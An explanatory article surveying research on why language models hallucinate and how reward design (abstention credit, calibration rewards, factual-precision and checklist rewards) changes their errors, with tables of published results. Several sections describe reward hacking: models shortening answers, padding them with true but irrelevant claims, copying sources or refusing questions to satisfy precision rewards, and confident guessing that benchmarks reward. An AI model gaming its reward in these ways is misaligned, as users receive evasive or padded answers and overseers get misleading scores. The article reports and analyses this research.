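Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

Their explanation starts with a task that is in a sense easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise "rejects" it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

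$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{test}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration. If the last two terms are negligible and a model misjudges 10% of the test items, at least 20% of its output must be wrong.

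The proof considers the two ways of misjudging an item. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model gives about a tenth of its total probability to the statements it rejects. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half the test.

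The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, since otherwise the model could reduce its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. The term |V|/|E| is also small for facts such as birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Judging validity is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model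 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that each fact is random, has one fixed wording and never appears in a false version. Real training text contains mistakes, which would push the error rate higher.

Models also make errors when they have all the information they need. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found one. Better reasoning removed this error, but it cannot give a model a birthday that was not in its training data.

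### When a guess pays

Developers could use later training to teach the model to abstain where it lacks a fact. Whether abstaining pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns r, and a wrong answer costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)c>r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1+c)>r+c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

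| Abstention earns (r) | Wrong answer costs (c) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, so always guess |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | t/(1 − t) | t |

In the last row, 1 + c equals 1/(1 − t), so c/(1 + c) equals t. A developer can therefore choose any threshold t and work out the penalty c. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9 points, as in the fix that SimpleQA's designers described. A threshold of 0.75 requires 3 points, although Kalai and colleagues print 2, apparently by mistake.

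Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including the science questions in GPQA and the programming tasks in SWE-bench, use right-or-wrong scoring (the first row of the table) and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Its grading guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

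"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that mainstream tests penalise wrong answers and state a confidence threshold in each question, for example "Answer only if you are > 0.75 confident". Researchers had used penalties before, but mostly in specialised hallucination tests and without telling the model. With an unstated penalty, a cautious model does better on some tests and a bold one on others. When the question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

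OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The table's last column applies a one-point penalty to the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

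On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, o4-mini places above the newer model by two percentage points, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The newer model mostly abstains where o4-mini guesses wrongly, and shows no sign of having learned more of these facts.

### Objections to this account

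Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, although several writers have called it inevitable in general. A program with a stored list of answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make a mistake. The inequality above allows this because the program is badly calibrated, which makes δ large. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but this program avoids it by declining to answer almost every question. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) give a more useful version of the inevitability claim. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

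Another possible objection concerns the definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines truth only by the source of the training documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 proof largely avoids this difficulty because the researcher can choose which statements count as errors, as long as the training text contains none of them.

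Kalai and colleagues argue that search tools don't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. They concede that their theory is crude for long answers, because it counts a biography with one false claim the same as one with twenty. It also doesn't account for hedging or for asking the user a question.

A more serious gap is that the proof shows guessing raises a score, but doesn't establish that scoring caused released models to guess. The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini can't establish this either, because the two models may differ in many other ways. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early models designed to spend more time thinking, abstained more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that they may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't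 know an answer. Reasoning models can therefore abstain often, like o1-preview, or almost never, like o4-mini. Measuring the reward's effect requires experiments that change the reward and keep the model fixed.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning weakens refusal

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often models refused unanswerable questions before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned nothing, so a model could gain by guessing but not by admitting that it did not know. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

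Refusal fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates ended at 1% or lower. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax".

To address this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit real problems by removing a condition, making one vague or adding an impossible one. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The solver can't identify the erased number without knowing where the integers start. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it explained what was missing and answered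 "I don't know".

In the new training mix, the model earns a point for refusing an unanswerable problem but still earns nothing for refusing an answerable one. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the new mix.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths (GSM8K) solved | Competition maths (AMC 2023) solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
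| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models recovered far more refusals than they had lost, but their scores on school maths fell by 2 to 5 points. Scores on the AMC problems fell further, but that set has only 40 problems, which Shi and colleagues ran eight times each. The smallest model barely responded to the training until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. When they made up 50%, accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

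The models did not learn new facts from this, and they may not have learned to recognise their own ignorance either. Suppose a model estimates a probability u that a question has no answer, and a probability p that it can solve the question if an answer exists. Refusing earns u on average, while answering earns (1 − u)p. When a question clearly has an answer, u is close to zero, so even a poor guess earns more on average than refusing. The reward teaches the model to spot questions that have no answer, but still encourages it to invent an answer when one exists and it can't find it.

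The results on factual questions are also hard to interpret. The test set consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The constant instruction to say "I don't know" may also have affected the results, since a Peking University and Xiaomi study discussed in the next section found that refusal depended on an explicit instruction. The training data also contained errors. When two of the authors checked a sample of o3-mini's edits, only 87% were correct.

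### A reward that separates silence from error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the second row of the table of thresholds, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The paper compares this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. For that reward, r = −1 and c = 1, so the formula gives a threshold of zero.

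Both versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the answer's reward and G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. An abstention earns 0, which is above the mean, so abstaining becomes more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The break-even point comes when right and wrong answers are equally common, as the threshold of 0.5 implies. With the two-valued reward, an abstention can never score above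 the mean.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They ran every test both closed-book and with retrieved documents. The table shows results per hundred questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the four sets.

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
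| Closed-book | None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning with relabelling (R-Tuning) | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| | Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With documents | None beyond the released model | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
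| | Supervised fine-tuning with relabelling (R-Tuning) | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

With the same model, questions and training method, the two-valued reward eliminated abstention, while the three-valued reward greatly increased it. This provides controlled evidence that Kalai and colleagues' argument had lacked.

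In the closed-book tests, TruthRL taught the model when to abstain. Wrong answers fell by 33 per hundred questions, and right answers fell by one. With the two-valued reward, the model abstained on about 15 fewer questions per hundred and gained about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones. That is roughly the success rate one would expect from guessing at questions it had previously declined, so there is little sign that this reward taught the model any facts.

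When the model was given documents, the two-valued reward added 14.5 right answers per hundred questions but removed only 8 abstentions, so the model must have become better at finding answers in the documents. TruthRL raised the number of right answers by a little under half as much. It produced 8 fewer right answers per hundred than the two-valued reward, but also 29 fewer wrong ones.

The TruthRL model was also better at choosing when to abstain than the model trained by relabelling. The closed-book R-Tuning model abstained almost as often but gave 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones. The researchers relabelled a question only after 256 failed attempts, so a hasty test of what the model knew can't explain this. Supervised fine-tuning itself probably caused some of the loss in accuracy, since ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers also lowered it. The difference was larger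 on GSM8K, the school maths set, which none of the models had trained on. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of the problems, while the TruthRL model abstained on 3% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% it had solved before training.

Wei, Yang and colleagues added relabelling to their reward by giving a point for abstaining on questions that the original model had always failed, but this brought no improvement. They suggest that the labels go out of date because what the model knows keeps changing during training.

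A similar problem may explain why preference training did worse. On the same four sets with documents, 51.1% of answers were wrong after DPO. Repeating DPO with newly generated pairs reduced this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. With TruthRL, which scores new answers throughout training, 18.8% were wrong.

The threshold formula also predicts the effect of changing the reward for abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested three values of this reward on CRAG with documents. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula with c = 1.

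| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with its reward, as predicted, but the sizes of the changes fit the prediction less well. When the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, the model gave up 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per hundred questions. About 63% of the answers it gave up were right, which is within the predicted range. But when the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% were right, well below the predicted 25% to 50%. So at −0.5 the model was still making guesses that its reward did not justify. These figures are only a rough check because they compare separately trained models, but they suggest that training doesn't reliably bring a model to the ideal threshold.

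The reward also depends on a reliable judge. TruthRL normally uses a language model to decide whether an answer is right. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced this judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave practically no right answers. A likely reason is that the checker rejected right answers that were worded in unexpected ways. If a judge accepts fewer than half of the right answers, even a model that is always right will lose points on average by answering.

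Larger models benefited too, but learning to abstain did not give them the knowledge they lacked. With TruthRL, Llama-3.3-70B's average share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, below the 28.3% of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025. However, GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for the trained Llama.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

TruthRL builds a single confidence threshold for answering into the model, which is inconvenient when some users want a best guess and others need near certainty. Alternatively, the model could answer every question and state its confidence, but ordinary training makes such statements unreliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

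Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term to the reward that scores stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19, and a wrong one loses 0.01.

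Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p, the answer's true chance of being right. At q = p the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right.

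Some confidence scores lack this second property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 + log 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the worse answer scores higher. A reward for calibration alone has a similar weakness, because the certainly wrong answer already gets the best possible score. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward of this kind, with no separate point for being right. Damani and colleagues warn that such rewards could lead larger models to give wrong answers on purpose, though they base this on the incentives and do not report that it has happened.

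Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering maths, science, common sense and general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, so lower is better.

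| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 on both kinds of test, as they would if the model claimed near-total certainty every time. RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA and much better calibrated. The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis.

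As with TruthRL, there is little sign that training added factual knowledge. Both rewards raised accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model had paragraphs to work from. Accuracy on the other datasets barely changed with the right-or-wrong reward and rose by about three points with RLCR.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline to answer either. The trained model still answered every HotpotQA question and got 38% of them wrong, so its hallucination rate hardly changed. Wei, Yang and colleagues note in their comparison of the two methods that even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers if it always answers. RLCR does provide a confidence score that developers can use to withhold doubtful answers, and they can change the threshold after training.

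That filter would be far from perfect, because withholding answers with low confidence would remove many right ones too. For a randomly chosen pair of right and wrong answers from HotpotQA, the RLCR model's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model, which is no better than chance. The RLCR model also remained overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, the model's confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

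## What happens when a model is trained to give accurate long answers?

A model that does not know a birthday can say "I don't know". But a question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" calls for a dozen facts, and the model may know only some of them. Rewards for short answers treat the whole answer as right, wrong or an abstention. A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so the obvious reward is factual precision, the share of its claims that are true. Several teams have trained models with such rewards since 2025. Their models made fewer false claims, but sometimes because they wrote less or changed the subject.

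### How a model can satisfy a precision reward

Using factual precision as the reward favours short answers, just as ranking preference pairs by precision does. A model can get the highest reward by stating only the fact it is most confident about.

This is reward hacking, or raising the training score in a way the designers did not want. The problem can build up during reinforcement learning because each round of shortening starts from the result of the last.

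Rewarding a model for the number of true claims it makes would discourage very short answers, but it can make the model drift off the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. When asked about Leon Wildes, the model gave an answer in which almost every claim was true but almost none was about him. It called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

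A model that answers from documents can also copy them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as another form of reward hacking, because checkers that compare each statement with its source favour copied text. It cites earlier research on search engines that write answers, which found that more precise citations went with more copying and with answers that readers found less useful.

### Meta's three-part reward

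Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, observed that two reasoning models were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. They suspected that reinforcement learning for the reasoning models had concentrated on maths and programming and neglected facts, so they set out to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about facts.

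Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions, such as how credit card interest is calculated. Llama-3.1-8B was shown two handwritten examples of careful reasoning, then wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 of these questions. In one example, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the assistant is unsure whether two or six people died at an earlier rally, so it decides to mention only "multiple casualties". The most precise answer to each question became the target for supervised fine-tuning.

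Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of continuing with the other 4,000 questions. For DPO, they again sampled ten answers to each question and picked the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths satisfied

$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right|\leq 0.1$$

where $l_c$ is the length of the preferred answer and $l_r$ that of the rejected one. If the rejected answer has 300 words, the preferred one must have between 270 and 330. This stops DPO from using brevity as a cue. About 3,700 questions yielded a suitable pair.

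For reinforcement learning, they used the following reward:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{preferred to the reference answer})$$

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third is μ if the original Llama, acting as judge, prefers the answer to one of its own, and zero otherwise. The judge is instructed to consider quality and not to check facts. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

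With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, an answer that beats the reference and has 27 of its 30 claims supported scores 0.87 + 0.03 + 0.1, or about 1.00. An answer that loses to the reference and has all three of its claims supported scores 0.75 + 0.01, or 0.76.

Such a reward requires fact-checking thousands of answers during training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer because it ran most steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by processing all the sentences together and running the searches in parallel. They used 32 high-end graphics processors just to extract and check claims.

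The table gives averages over the six question sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | baseline |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then DPO with length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
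| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on preference pairs chosen for factuality often shortens a model's answers, but matching the lengths of the two answers in each pair prevented this. After DPO, answers contained more supported claims than the original model's, but the judge rated them much worse. Reinforcement learning reached the same precision as DPO with more detail and no apparent loss of quality.

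The trained model made only slightly more supported claims than the original on LongFact (37.2 versus 36.8), but far more on Factory, a set of especially hard questions (20.2 versus 7.8). The judge preferred the trained model's answers to Factory questions only 47.1% of the time, so some of the additional claims may not have been useful. The overall gain may also be slightly smaller than the 23% that Chen and colleagues report, because the original model's six published scores average 24.1, not 23.5. That would make the gain about 20%.

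One published example shows the intended behaviour. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model omitted both and added the hospital's address.

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, Chen and colleagues trained further models with some terms switched off.

| Reward terms | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
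|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward measured only precision, the model gained 24.7 points of precision, but its answers lost more comparisons than they won. Adding the detail term raised both factual measures and gave the model the highest precision of the six, yet its answers did even worse in the judge's comparisons. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were true but irrelevant.

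The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%. The model trained this way is the paper's main result, so its reward had no detail term. With a strong detail term, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate fell back below 50%.

The relevance term may not reliably prevent filler. Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, found that the term contributed little to the total reward in their runs, and that biographies with more true but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards. For every long-answer method they tested, about two fifths of the answers contained such filler. The term allows this because an answer that already beats the reference can include some filler and still beat it.

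Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results. They also used VeriScore both to help train the model and to grade it, although with different language models inside VeriScore for the two tasks.

### When a single false claim costs everything

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi trained two small reasoning models on short and long answers together. The models were Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

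For short answers, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0, and an answer in an unusable format −0.2. With these values, guessing scores higher on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%. The questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and from maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer.

The long questions were of two kinds. For some, the model received a web text of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and a question about it. The others were open-ended questions built from trivia that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. The judge had source documents for these questions, but the model did not. The reward was

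$$R=f_{\text{claim}}-0.2\,p_{\text{format}}-0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if the judge finds every claim supported and 0 if it finds a single one unsupported. The penalty $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for faults such as repetition or garbled text. The penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is meant to discourage thin answers. It is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions and 0 for a rich one.

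The density penalty is too small to offset the added risk of error in a longer answer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of having no errors, and one with fifteen has a 46% chance. Even after the full penalty, the five-claim answer scores 0.57 on average, compared with 0.46 for the fifteen-claim answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should check the model's reasoning. Checking every step helped with document questions but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the judge counted tentative ideas as false claims although the model later corrected them. The tables below therefore give two versions, one in which the judge saw only the answer and one in which it also saw the model's summary of its reasoning. The first table gives percentages for short questions.

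| Test | MiMo: before | MiMo: answer / with summary | Qwen3-4B: before | Qwen3-4B: answer / with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, right | 36.5 | 43.3 / 45.9 | 33.7 | 41.2 / 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5 | 26.9 / 27.9 | 65.9 | 18.8 / 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, right | 1.9 | 1.9 / 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1 | 12.4 / 14.2 | 70.6 | 5.0 / 13.0 |
| Unanswerable maths, recognised | 40.6 | 82.0 / 84.4 | 5.5 | 78.1 / 74.2 |
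| AIME 2024, solved | 49.2 | 66.6 / 65.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 / 62.5 |
| AIME 2025, solved | 39.2 | 49.2 / 52.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 / 47.5 |

Wrong answers fell steeply on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Right answers rose only on TriviaQA, and the models had trained on questions from its training set. On SimpleQA, right answers stayed at about 2% for MiMo and fell for Qwen3-4B, so there is little sign that the models learned new facts.

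The models became cautious before they became more accurate. During the first 40 of 140 training steps, MiMo's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply while its right answers barely increased. Right answers rose clearly only after the hallucination rate had levelled off. This order makes sense because the same "I don't know" works for any question, while every right answer is different.

The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues tested the model without this instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message.

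Results on AIME, an American maths competition, were mixed. MiMo improved by 10 to 17 points, but Qwen3-4B got worse in three of its four results and stayed level in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-4B partly unlearned earlier skills because their maths data were worse than the data Alibaba had already used.

Both models made far fewer claims in long answers. Qwen3-4B's biographies in the FActScore test went from 16.6 claims to 5.2 when the judge saw only the answer, and to 8.0 when it also saw the summary. Multiplying the number of claims by the share supported gives the number of true claims, and the rest are counted as false. Each cell in the next table gives true claims, then false claims, per answer.

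| Model | Training | Questions about a document | Biographies (FActScore) | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | Before | 12.1 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 3.6 |
| | Judge saw the answer | 5.9 / 0.3 | 3.1 / 6.5 | 14.4 / 1.5 |
| | Judge also saw the summary | 5.1 / 0.3 | 3.1 / 8.2 | 14.5 / 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 7.1 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 11.8 | 20.3 / 2.3 |
| | Judge saw the answer | 4.2 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 10.8 / 0.4 |
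| | Judge also saw the summary | 3.9 / 0.3 | 6.1 / 1.9 | 14.3 / 0.4 |

Whether this was a good trade depends on how often the model was wrong before training. Most claims in the original biographies were false, so shortening them removed mainly errors, and in one version Qwen3-4B gained true claims. On LongFact, about nine in ten of Qwen3-4B's claims were already true, and training removed six to ten true claims per answer along with about two false ones.

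The share of answers without any error rose more sharply, from 5% to 44% for Qwen3-4B's biographies, but this measure counts an answer with no claims as correct. Wang and colleagues read the answers and found that Qwen3-4B had declined about 30% of the biography questions and MiMo about 20%. Refusals could therefore account for about 30 of Qwen3-4B's 44 percentage points, and for nearly all of the rise from 1% to 21% in MiMo's better version. Declining to write about an obscure person is often sensible, but a reader who saw only the share of error-free answers would assume they were all accurate biographies.

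Wang and colleagues recognised the brevity as reward hacking and tried two corrections. One gave a new answer a point when a judge rated it more informative than the original model's answer, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims hardly changed. The researchers suspect the original answers contained so many errors that the judge still rated the short, accurate ones higher. A bonus that nearly every answer gets has almost no effect, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question with one another.

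The other correction divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original model's answer, with the ratio capped at 1. The answers became longer but were the least accurate on all three tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer with one error has already lost its accuracy point, so more false claims raise the ratio without lowering the accuracy score.

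### Rewarding the content that a question calls for

Neither correction specified what a good answer should contain. To address this, the same team gave each question its own checklist in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of points, and an open model from OpenAI merges the two lists into one with at most 25 points, some required and some optional.

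An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points. Optional points can add another 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required one. If a checklist has ten required points and five optional ones, an answer with seven required points scores 0.56 however many optional ones it includes. An answer with all ten required points and two optional ones scores 0.88.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 questions with five rewards. In the next table, G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, C is the checklist score, F is the number of supported sentences, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. They adapted the reward with F and W from Meta's, replacing factual precision with the all-or-nothing G.

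The first three measures are averages over FACTS Grounding (questions about a document), LongFact, and FActScore biographies written with and without the subject's Wikipedia article. The last two, CL-bench and creative writing, come from tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench also uses checklists, and the creative-writing figure is the share of comparisons won against a fixed model.

| Model | Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
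|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (original) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| | Grounding only: G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| | Adapted from Meta: G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1W | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| | 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| | Soft combined: 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| | Checklist only: C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
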